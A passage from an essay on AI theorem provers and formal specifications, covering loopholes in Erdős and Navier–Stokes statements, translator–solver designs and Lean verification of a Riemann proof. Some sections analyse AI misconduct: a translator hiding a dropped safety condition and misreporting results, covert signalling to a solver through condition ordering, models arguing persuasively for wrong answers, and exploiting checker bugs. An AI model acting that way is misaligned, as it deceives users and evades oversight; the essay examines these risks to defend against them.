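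Aristotle's proof doesn't cover a harder version of the problem that Erdős also posed in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. That version leaves out the smallest powers, the 1s, so the merged list begins 3, 4, 7 and Brown's criterion fails at the first entry. It also requires that the starting numbers have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

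Accounts of the case mention two easily confused defects, one of which is in Erdős's own writing. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Bloom was more cautious in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). He thought Erdős might have miswritten the hard version in two 1997 problem collections, where the easy version appears, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, so Erdős and his co-authors may have missed it.

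The other defect was in the Lean statement, which at first contained an unintended extra condition that made it weaker than the printed question. Aristotle's proof never used the condition, so it answered the printed question anyway. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization that went unnoticed until an AI found a trivial proof. This is fair if the term includes errors in the source, since the loophole was already in the 1997 question and a perfect translation would have been just as easy to prove.

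In the same thread, before anyone had settled how important the result was, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who cares about Erdős's problems to confirm that the statement was right. The corrected Lean entry, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, now has the easy and hard versions as separate theorems.

Problem 728 had a similar defect, but people repaired it before an AI solved it. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the question is how large the gap a + b − n can be. The original wording asked only for a gap larger than a multiple of log n. Setting a and b equal to n meets that condition trivially, because the two products are then identical and the gap is n, which is far larger than log n. Users of Bloom's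 website worked out that Erdős must have wanted a gap of about the size of log n, and added an upper limit. An AI then solved the new version more or less autonomously. Tao described the result as a solution in the spirit of the problem, as the community had reconstructed it.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official statement, which lists four alternatives and accepts a proof of any one:

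- A: in infinite space, with no outside force, a smooth start always leads to smooth motion.
- B: the same holds for motion that repeats periodically in space.
- C: in infinite space, there is a smooth start and a smooth outside force for which smooth motion breaks down.
- D: the same holds for periodic motion.

C is not the opposite of A. If a fluid could break down with no outside force, C would be true, because a force of zero is a smooth force. But C could also be true because some other smooth force causes a breakdown, and then A might be true as well. A proof of C would therefore settle the official problem, but it might not show whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

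In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite. OpenAI had given A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours to produce the proof. Another model took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean.

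The translation into Lean doesn't seem to be the problem. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the collection's existing statement and changed only technical details such as notation. People can still disagree about whether the official statement poses the right problem. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the problem without an outside force because they assumed it made no difference. The proof depends on the force, and it was unclear whether anyone could extend the proof to the unforced case. Some mathematicians might therefore say that OpenAI had solved the problem only through a loophole.

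Fefferman, by contrast, was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If the specification gap is the difference between a statement and what its author meant, his reaction suggests there was little or no gap.

The comparison with the empty list also understates the difficulty of the proof. Fefferman's statement requires a smooth force, which rules out the easy solution of pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The proof builds on ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced breakdowns with rougher forces. Those breakdowns did not qualify, and the hard part was producing one with a smooth force.

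But the official statement had many readers besides its author, and those who wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without an external force still don't know. A specification for a drug or a tram line that thousands of people rely on can likewise match what its author meant and still miss what many of them wanted. In this case, the proof was also not easy enough to raise suspicion, since finding it took some 130 billion tokens of AI output.

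### Does ignorance of people make the gap worse?

A human-blind solver can't guess what anyone meant. Most mathematicians would see that a "shorter period" of zero doesn't count, because they know why somebody would ask about the shortest one. A solver that knows only formal logic has no reason to prefer the intended condition to the one in the file. For the same reason, a solver asked for a light bracket could return no bracket. The gap between the formal statement and the intended one therefore seems worse for such a solver, and a more capable solver can find more loopholes.

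That argument assumes that a system that understands people will act on what they meant. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover both learned from human writing, and both found proofs that depended on someone's mistake. Their training rewarded proofs that Lean accepted, whether or not the statement was the one its author wanted. Knowledge of people therefore reduces the gap only if the system also has an incentive to use it.

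A human-blind solver's ignorance also has an advantage, because the solver doesn't cover up the mistake. A system with a human model might detect the faulty condition about periods, prove the intended theorem instead without saying so, and leave the bad statement in place. That helps once, but it can do harm if an engineer later builds on the statement as written. Worse, the system could make the trivial proof look like a real one. Wen and colleagues trained a question-answering model that learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers. A human-blind solver returns the empty list, so the user can see that something is wrong.

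The size of this advantage depends on whether people can see the mistake in the answer. An empty list is obvious, and so is a proof about short words that never mentions a short word. But if the chemist's specification leaves out liver damage, the solver returns a molecule that looks like any other drug candidate, and the mistake shows up only in tests on animals or patients. In mathematics, proving the wrong theorem mostly wastes time and causes some embarrassment, so the solver's ignorance of people may be a mild advantage there. For drugs and bridges it looks like a disadvantage, because people can't easily inspect what matters.

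Some precautions don't require a human model. Before it starts on the task, a solver could report whether the conditions contradict each other, which of them its answer never used, and the simplest answers that satisfy them all. For the sorting specification, the simplest answer would be the empty list. The checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built already look for contradictions, counterexamples and variables that play no role, using only logic and arithmetic. Someone still has to recognise that a specification is bad, but these reports make that easier.

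They also reveal little about missing conditions. For example, the mathematics of a tram line doesn't indicate that people sleep at night. To find such omissions, a reviewer has to know what people want, and the reviewer can be an AI. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general language model from 2025, problems stated in both English and Lean. It caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models would probably do better, but any system that is good at this job has a model of humans, so developers who don't want the solver to have one must keep the reviewer separate from it.

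## A translator that knows people in front of a solver that does not

Developers can apply the same separation to the whole interface. A translator that understands people turns requests in ordinary language into formal specifications, and a solver that knows nothing about people works only from those specifications. This spares users from learning a formal language without requiring the solver to learn how people talk.

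### The design in six steps

For the chemist who wants a thrombin blocker, it would work like this:

1. The chemist types a request in English.
2. The translator, a general language model that knows a lot about people, writes a specification. It may first ask how much bleeding is acceptable.
3. The chemist checks the specification, probably by reading an English version of it and looking at molecules that would pass or fail.
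4. The solver, which knows only chemistry, receives the specification and returns a molecule.
5. A program checks the molecule against the specification.
6. The translator explains the result in English.

The solver receives only the specification and perhaps the program's verdict, and the chemist learns about the solver's work almost entirely through the translator.

Planning software already works much like this. In *LLM+P* (2023), a language model translates a problem into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), listing the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The language model puts the plan back into ordinary language, as *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) explains. The planner is a conventional search program that learns nothing from data, so it is human-blind in the strictest sense.

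The translation is the weak point. In one example from *LLM+P*, GPT-4 wrote a file that looked like correct PDDL but used a made-up term, "empty", and left out the fact that one block starts on the table. A program can catch the made-up term by checking the file against a list of permitted terms. The missing fact is harder to catch because a file without it is still valid PDDL, but describes a different situation.

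Newer models still make such mistakes, but less often. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models translated goals that video game testers had written informally. The occasional failures came from ambiguous wording and from limits in the formal description of the game.

### Geometry without human examples

A planner is limited because it doesn't learn. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, the best example of a solver that learns but has almost no knowledge of people. It combines an engine that applies fixed rules of geometry with a small language model that suggests extra points to draw. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine gets stuck, the language model suggests the midpoint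 of BC, and the engine completes the proof.

The language model was trained without any human text or problems. The developers generated random diagrams and had the engine deduce what it could from each, which produced 100 million theorems and proofs for training. The model has a vocabulary of only 757 tokens. Most of its training theorems lack the symmetry that people like in a geometry problem. People did choose the engine's rules and the permitted constructions, such as taking the centre of a triangle, but it is hard to see how a solver could use these against anyone.

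Knowledge of people doesn't seem to have helped much with this task. On 30 Olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 15 with GPT-4 suggesting the extra points, and 25 with the small model. GPT-4 is an old model, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents a solver that has no neural network and solves 28 of the 30. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained from scratch in geometric notation with models fine-tuned after learning mathematics in natural language. The two kinds did about equally well, though a combination worked best.

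People translated the problems for the first AlphaGeometry by hand. In its language, the goal of the task about the triangle looks like this:

```
eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

This means the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. A simple template turned the finished proofs into English. The coach of the US Olympiad team recommended full marks for the proofs from two years of the competition. So in a narrow field, step six doesn't require a system that knows people.

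Even a careful translation by hand can lose part of the problem. A problem from 2004 asks for a proof that a point P lies between B and C, but AlphaGeometry proved only that P is on the line through them. Its proof also never used the given condition that another point is the midpoint of BC. Trinh and colleagues correctly present this as the discovery of a more general theorem, but that theorem doesn't guarantee that P is between B and C. An unused condition can therefore be a sign that the formal goal is too weak.

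For AlphaGeometry 2, Google's Gemini model translated each problem five times and then merged the results. It got 33 of 44 problems right.

The main drawback of this approach is its narrow coverage. AlphaGeometry 2's language still can't express inequalities, three-dimensional geometry or problems with a variable number of points. To extend the method to another field, developers would need a way to generate random problems in that field and an engine that can draw deductions from them. Trinh and colleagues say building such an engine takes deep expertise in the field.

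### AlphaProof and the general models of 2026

AlphaProof handles a much wider range of mathematics, but it also has some knowledge of people. Hubert and colleagues say it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical texts. When they discuss whether the test problems could have leaked into training, they call this data "a broad web corpus" that may have included discussions of Olympiad problems in ordinary language. They removed all Lean code from the pretraining data, which protects the test but does not filter out information about people.

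At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems for AlphaProof by hand, and one problem took them more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three problems, the same three that AlphaProof solved. The translator and solver roles also overlapped, because Gemini, a model with knowledge of people, did part of the mathematics. Some problems ask for an unknown answer, such as all functions with a certain property, and a proof can't start until somebody proposes one. Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each of these problems, and AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong ones for two of the problems but only 7% for the hardest.

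| System | Who translated the problems | What the solver learned from | Human-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner in *LLM+P* | A language model | Nothing | Yes |
| AlphaGeometry | People | Random diagrams | Very nearly |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | People, and Gemini in a separate test | Random diagrams, with some models pretrained on natural language | Only in part |
| AlphaProof | People at the Olympiad, Gemini for training | Human text and code, human proofs, then its own attempts | No |

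The best-known results of 2026 came from systems that reverse this design, with general language models reasoning in ordinary language first and the formal version coming afterwards as a check. OpenAI's agents, for example, found their Navier–Stokes proof before another model put it into Lean. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related project in which Anthropic's Claude put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, working towards formal statements supplied by mathematicians. An expert review found that Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but wrote poor definitions. This is a problem for a translator because the kernel checks only the proofs, so it would not catch a poor definition.

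Here formal language makes a solver's answers more trustworthy but does not keep the solver ignorant of people. Developers of a human-blind solver are also competing with these results. The clearly human-blind systems have done well only in narrow areas, and nobody knows whether one could reach this level across mathematics.

### A question that gets a proof but no answer

Questions are harder to translate than claims because a proof assistant needs a statement that is true or false, and a question such as "Is there a whole number n with n² + 1 = 0?" is neither. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in translating them.

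The translator could write that such a number exists. The answer is no, because a square is never negative, so the solver would be trying to prove something false. A translator that doesn't know the answer might therefore try to stay neutral:

```
theorem question :
  (∃ n : ℤ, n^2 + 1 = 0) ∨ ¬ (∃ n : ℤ, n^2 + 1 = 0) :=
  Classical.em _
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the whole numbers, including negative ones, while ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". So the theorem claims that either there is such a number or there isn't. The last line, which is the entire proof, cites the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Lean accepts it, and would accept the same line for any other yes-or-no question, however hard. The proof is correct but doesn't show which side is true.

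The simplest remedy is to have the solver try to prove both the statement and its opposite, and see which attempt succeeds. AlphaProof already tries both during training. Hirtz and colleagues instead suggest changing the task so that the solver must return a definite choice along with its proof. This is hard to enforce. They warn that one version still has a loophole unless the checker rejects certain axioms of classical logic that many ordinary proofs in Mathlib also use.

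A similar trick works on questions that ask for every solution. If the task is to find all real numbers with x² − 4 = 0, the translator may ask for a set that contains exactly those numbers. The solver can then return "the set of all x with x² − 4 = 0", which is correct but useless. Asking for a list forces the solver to write out 2 and −2, but this works only when there are finitely many solutions.

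The translator could also guess the answer and put it into the statement. When Hirtz and colleagues had a model translate problems in one step, it did this 70.9% of the time, even with feedback to correct its drafts. Many of the guesses were wrong, which made the statements impossible to prove. Their system, Sage, divides the work into stages and forbids guessing, which cut the rate to 2.7%. Finding the answer is the solver's job, and a translator can do it well only if it is also strong at mathematics.

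### How often translations are right

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested translation and proof together. The system had to read competition problems in English, translate them into Lean and prove them. It got credit only if the theorem it proved matched the original problem. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for the best translator and 69% for a leading prover. If success at translation and success at proof were independent, the whole system should have solved about 67% of the problems, but it solved about 36%.

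Part of the explanation is that people had made many of the benchmark's own Lean statements too easy, which inflated the provers' scores. With a corrected benchmark, the best combination reached 70%. The translators' scores were inflated too, because they came from an AI judge that translated each Lean statement back into English and compared the result with the original. In one half of the benchmark, this judge passed 97.5% of the translations by a translator called Herald, but human experts passed only 62.7%.

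The judge wasn't simply too generous. When Herald had only one attempt per problem, an AI judge passed 49.6% of its translations and people passed 55.3%. The 97.5% comes from allowing up to 128 attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations, and the translator gets a certain problem wrong every time. If its mistakes vary, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of 128 attempts is

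1 − 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 99.9%

A judge that is quite reliable on a single translation can therefore be nearly worthless if the system keeps producing translations until one passes, even if the translator isn't trying to fool anyone.

Newer systems do better, though each figure comes from a different test:

| Translator | What it translated | Right in one attempt | At least one of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
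| AlphaProof's translator | 50 Olympiad problems | 60% | |
| Sage | 175 Olympiad problems | 60.0% | 87.4% |
| Sage | 300 competition problems, mostly questions | 50.3% | 73.3% |
| AIProver alone | Research-level theorems and proofs | | 36.7% |

People judged AlphaProof's translator, while an AI judged Sage. AIProver, Jana and colleagues' system, is also available as an add-on for coding agents, and it raised Claude Code's accuracy on the research-level test from 41.9% to 79.8%. But the last column of the table makes all these systems look slightly better than they are, because a user who gets four translations still has to work out which one is right.

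Lean's acceptance of a translation is very weak evidence that the translation is right, especially in research mathematics. Jana and colleagues cite a test in which Lean accepted 61.8% of the best system's statements, but only 11.2% had the intended meaning.

### Ways to check a translation

Translating back lets people check a specification without learning the formal language. A second model, which is not given the request, translates the formal statement into English, and the user compares that English with the request. This works only if the second model translates the statement literally, including anything odd. Given the condition about periods that allows zero, it may instead describe what the author presumably meant, which would hide the mistake.

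Comparing several translations, as AlphaProof's translator did by majority voting, catches random mistakes. It is much less effective against mistakes that most translators would make. If requests always leave out the same thing, five copies of one model may agree on a wrong specification.

A prover can also try to show that two formal statements are equivalent. Hubert and colleagues did this to train their translator. When they had a known correct Lean version of a problem, they used a weak version of AlphaProof to try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to it. They kept the translations for which it found a proof as training examples, so no person had to judge them. Without a known correct version, a proof of equivalence shows only that two translations agree.

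Equivalence proofs also become less informative as provers improve. In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. A prover strong enough to prove both could certify 2 + 2 = 4 as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. A weak prover is better for checking translations because it can usually prove equivalence only when the two statements are closely related.

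People and programs can also test a specification on cases where they know the right result. The chemist could check that it accepts a safe drug already on the market and rejects a known poison. AlphaProof's developers had the prover quickly try to prove or disprove new translations, which exposes many that are trivial or contradictory.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) combined several checks for planning problems. Programs checked that the translator's file was legal, that it used only permitted terms and that a planner could find a valid plan. A language model then compared the file with the original description, and the translator had up to three attempts. Files that passed every check often still differed from the reference versions prepared by people. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a problem can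 be written well in more than one way. But in the main experiment the same model wrote and checked the files, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern.

All of these checks are better at finding accidents than at finding something the translator did on purpose.

### Does the danger move to the translator?

The safety argument for the two-part design has five premises:

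1. The solver starts without a human model.
2. The specifications don't give it one.
3. Without a human model, it can't deliberately mislead people.
4. The translator has a human model but can't do much harm.
5. People or programs notice when the translator gets something wrong.

If all five premises are true, people can use a very powerful solver without worrying that it will manipulate them. Premise 1 holds for the planner and very nearly for AlphaGeometry, but not for AlphaProof. Premise 3 is plausible, although a solver with no knowledge of people can still produce an answer that happens to fool them. Premises 4 and 5 are the most doubtful.

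One objection is that this design only moves the danger to the translator, which knows people, decides what the solver works on and controls most of what the user sees. The translator could leave the liver test out of the chemist's specification and then report that the molecule had passed every safety test, even if the solver and the checking program both worked perfectly.

The translator can also use a powerful solver. Even if it can't design a dangerous molecule itself, it can write a specification for one, and a solver that has no knowledge of people can't detect that anything is wrong. So the pair can be much more dangerous than the translator alone, and it makes little sense to call the pair human-blind because the solver is.

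A defender of the design can reply that the translator may be much weaker than the solver, since translating a problem can be much easier than solving it. The geometry results support this. Gemini translated 33 of 44 Olympiad problems for Chervonyi and colleagues, but neither a Gemini reasoning model nor OpenAI's o1 proved any of the 50 problems in their test. A weaker system should also be easier to supervise, and people already use general language models for many other things, so this translator would not be a new kind of risk.

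But a weak translator makes more mistakes. Hirtz and colleagues ran Sage with three successive Qwen models, giving it written solutions to work from each time, and accuracy rose from 30.3% to 77.3% to 85.7%. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that formalization itself takes background knowledge and problem-solving skill. A system that can write the right definitions for research-level problems probably understands the subject well enough to do some of the research. Developers may then have to choose between an accurate translator and one they can trust not to scheme.

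The other reply is that the translator's output is short enough for people to check. The thrombin specification has five conditions, and anyone can save it, test it and show it to an expert. This is an improvement over a single system that does everything, where a harmful change to the task might exist only as numbers inside a network. The reply gets weaker as specifications get longer. The Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions missed many mistakes even though nobody was trying to trick them, and a translator that can predict what people overlook could exploit this.

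Developers can take away some of the translator's power:

- Its training can reward agreement with known correct statements, as AlphaProof's did, and not users' approval, which would teach it to please them.
- A different company's model can translate the answer back, so that one system doesn't control both ends.
- In narrow fields, a template can replace the model on the way back.
- The operators can allow the solver to run only on specifications that a person has approved, so the translator can't submit tasks of its own.

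With these limits, the design seems to reduce the danger when the specification is short and the answer needs little explanation, as in Olympiad geometry. It does much less for something like a new drug or a transit system. There the specification contains many judgements about people, the user depends on the translator to explain them, and a mistake may not show up until somebody gets hurt. (Long proofs have a similar problem, because people may need a system that knows them to explain the steps.)

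### What the solver can learn from the translator

Premise 2 is less secure with a language model as translator than with a person who writes specifications by hand. The model can write far more of them, which gives the solver plenty of opportunity to learn patterns in the translator's output. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements from a Gemini-based translator. For each very hard problem, Gemini also wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, and AlphaProof trained on those before it tried the problem again.

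Most of those habits concern mathematics, such as a preference for certain definitions. But a solver could also learn which conditions the translator tends to forget, because a forgotten condition often makes a problem easier. Language models learn from human writing, so people may forget some of the same conditions. The solver would then have learned a little about human oversights without seeing any human writing, though it would have no reason to connect this with people.

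A translator could also pass information to the solver on purpose. Ten conditions can be listed in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone can carry almost 22 bits without changing the task. The solver would have to be able to decode the message, which is unlikely unless the two systems trained together.

Operators can close this channel by having a simple program sort the conditions and rename all the variables before they reach the solver. Rosa and colleagues already ignore names and order when they compare planning problems, though only to measure accuracy. No program can remove every such choice, because the translator can also choose between statements that look completely different but mean the same thing.

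Developers can reduce the problem much further by keeping the translator's work out of training. AlphaGeometry trained only on random diagrams and received translated problems only after training. AlphaProof, however, solved many problems that search alone had not by training further on variants generated by Gemini, so giving up such training to keep the solver from learning about people would probably make it weaker.

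## Answers that machines can check and people cannot follow

Even if the translator states the task faithfully and the solver answers it correctly, the user may end up with an answer that nobody understands. A simple template could put AlphaGeometry's proofs into English, but some answers are far too long or too strange for that. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from an answer:

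- assurance that it is correct
- the reason it is correct
- the ability to use it, for instance to prove another theorem or to build a part
- the ability to notice what nobody asked for, such as a missing safety feature or a more general theorem.

A short proof usually provides all four. Someone who follows the solution to the easy version of Erdős Problem 124 knows that it is correct and why. They can try Brown's criterion on other lists of numbers, and they may notice that it stops working when the lists leave out the 1s. A very long proof written by an AI may provide only the assurance and some of the uses.

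### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

Mathematicians extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given number can differ from a smooth estimate, which is why much of number theory depends on them.

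On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, and that Alpöge said he had not mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge also said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted a few days later that this number was a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages. A mathematician reading 20 pages every working day would need about 12 years to finish it.

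The checking took about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof. They had confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
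3. The code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. Two separate programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Many checkers were used because, earlier in the year, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner had not seen an AI agent do this unless someone asked it to, but wrote a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

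### What people had to read

People did have to read the statement, which in Mathlib looks like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here ℂ stands for the complex numbers and `s.re` for the real part of s. The conditions restrict s to zeros of the zeta function and exclude −2, −4, −6 and so on. They also exclude 1, where the sum has no finite value but Lean still requires the function to have one. A reader also has to check the definition of `riemannZeta` and everything it depends on.

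Nobody has to read the proof to be sure of the theorem, because the kernel checks the proof and nothing that appears only inside it can change the theorem's meaning. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform for putting mathematics into Lean that divides the work on this basis. People review the goal, the definitions it depends on and a few milestones, and AI agents can freely add other theorems.

The Riemann hypothesis was a convenient case because its statement is short and predates the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude. Other results are harder to check. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, Kevin Buzzard's project to teach mathematicians Lean, discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. To confirm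 that the theorem is the intended one, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made it false.

The theorem "checked in Lean" may also differ from the one in the headline. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts in his post about 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it did.

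### Using a theorem without knowing why it is true

People could use the Riemann hypothesis immediately. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results no longer need the "if". For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than

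√x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. Up to 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 billion billion primes, and the estimate is off by at most 18 billion. Anyone can rely on this bound without reading a line of the proof.

A program can use the theorem too. Maier reports that combining the proof with an existing formalization yields Robin's inequality,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n

for every whole number n above 5,040, where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, for instance, and the limit is about 39,878. Nobody had to understand the proof to get this result.

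In the days after the announcement, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). People did know a little. On the first day, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had published a map of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It explains that a zero to the right of the line would push certain sums over prime numbers past a limit. The hard part of the proof shows that these sums stay below the limit over long enough ranges, and a known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. But nobody could explain the hard part or why it works.

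It is less clear than it used to be that building on a proof requires understanding it. McBurnett reports that within ten days a company called Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis, so far on the assumption that three published theorems hold. AI systems may be able to reuse an argument before people have understood it, which would leave human readers even less chance of catching up.

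### Does a proof need a reader?

Some mathematicians and philosophers think that something nobody can understand doesn't do the job of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because they let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a reader can check the argument alone, but only if it is intelligible and people can share it. Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can understand them and have developed ways over centuries of catching the errors together.

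De Toffoli and Duede's argument is weakest where it claims that people must understand a proof to check it for themselves. Someone who runs Lean's kernel, con-leche and nanoda doesn't have to take Alpöge's word, or Anthropic's. They do rely on programs and hardware, but a person who reads a thousand-page proof relies on their own memory and attention, which fail more often. Some human papers already depend heavily on trust. Live Science quotes an interviewee on papers with 20 authors who each understand only their own part. So De Toffoli and Duede give good reason to think that something is missing from the Riemann proof, but much weaker reason to doubt the theorem.

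The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and denies that any mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. Hardly any human proof of similar importance has had checks like these, though. Alessandro Masullo's claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis, announced at about the same time, was entirely human work, and people could read its 940 pages. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents put it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. It is harder to answer the association's other complaint, that no person can take responsibility for a proof that no person understands and that researchers become dependent on machines that a few companies control.

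Three months earlier, Terence Tao had made a more practical case in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which describes problem solving as a chain that only starts with finding a proof. Somebody has to verify the proof and explain it, other mathematicians have to accept it and use it in their own work, and eventually it should enter the textbooks in its most natural form. Tao calls the later steps "proof digestion" and wants mathematicians to give more credit for them and less for being first. AI speeds up finding and checking proofs much more than the other steps, so undigested proofs will pile up. He expects this to hurt applications too, because many become possible only after people have thoroughly reworked a theory.

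Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis had a correct but incomplete proof in November 2026.

The opposing view is that the purpose of a proof is to establish what is true. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. If P and "P implies Q" are on the list, one may add Q. The definition doesn't require a reader, and Alpöge's files satisfy it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics most for its consistency and reliability in support of science and civilization.

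In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on many computer calculations. Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* recounts that after four years, 12 referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Clearer writing would not have removed their remaining doubt. Hales then led a long project to formalize the proof.

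Much of this dispute is about which of the four things people should want most. An engineer who needs a bound on prime numbers needs only the assurance, while a student who wants to prove the next theorem needs the reason. Delaying publication until somebody could explain the proof well would have kept hundreds of results conditional without helping the engineer. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, not only for true statements. That seems right about why most mathematicians do mathematics. But a human-blind solver could still be useful without explanations, since most people who would use its results are not mathematicians.

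### A colouring and a circuit

Proofs that nobody can follow are older than modern AI. The logic solver that settled the colouring problem for a² + b² = c² in 2016 produced a list of 7,824 colours, which a laptop can check in moments, and a proof that no colouring works once 7,825 is included. The proof had to rule out more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek had a computer split the problem into about a trillion cases, and the resulting proof takes up 200 terabytes.

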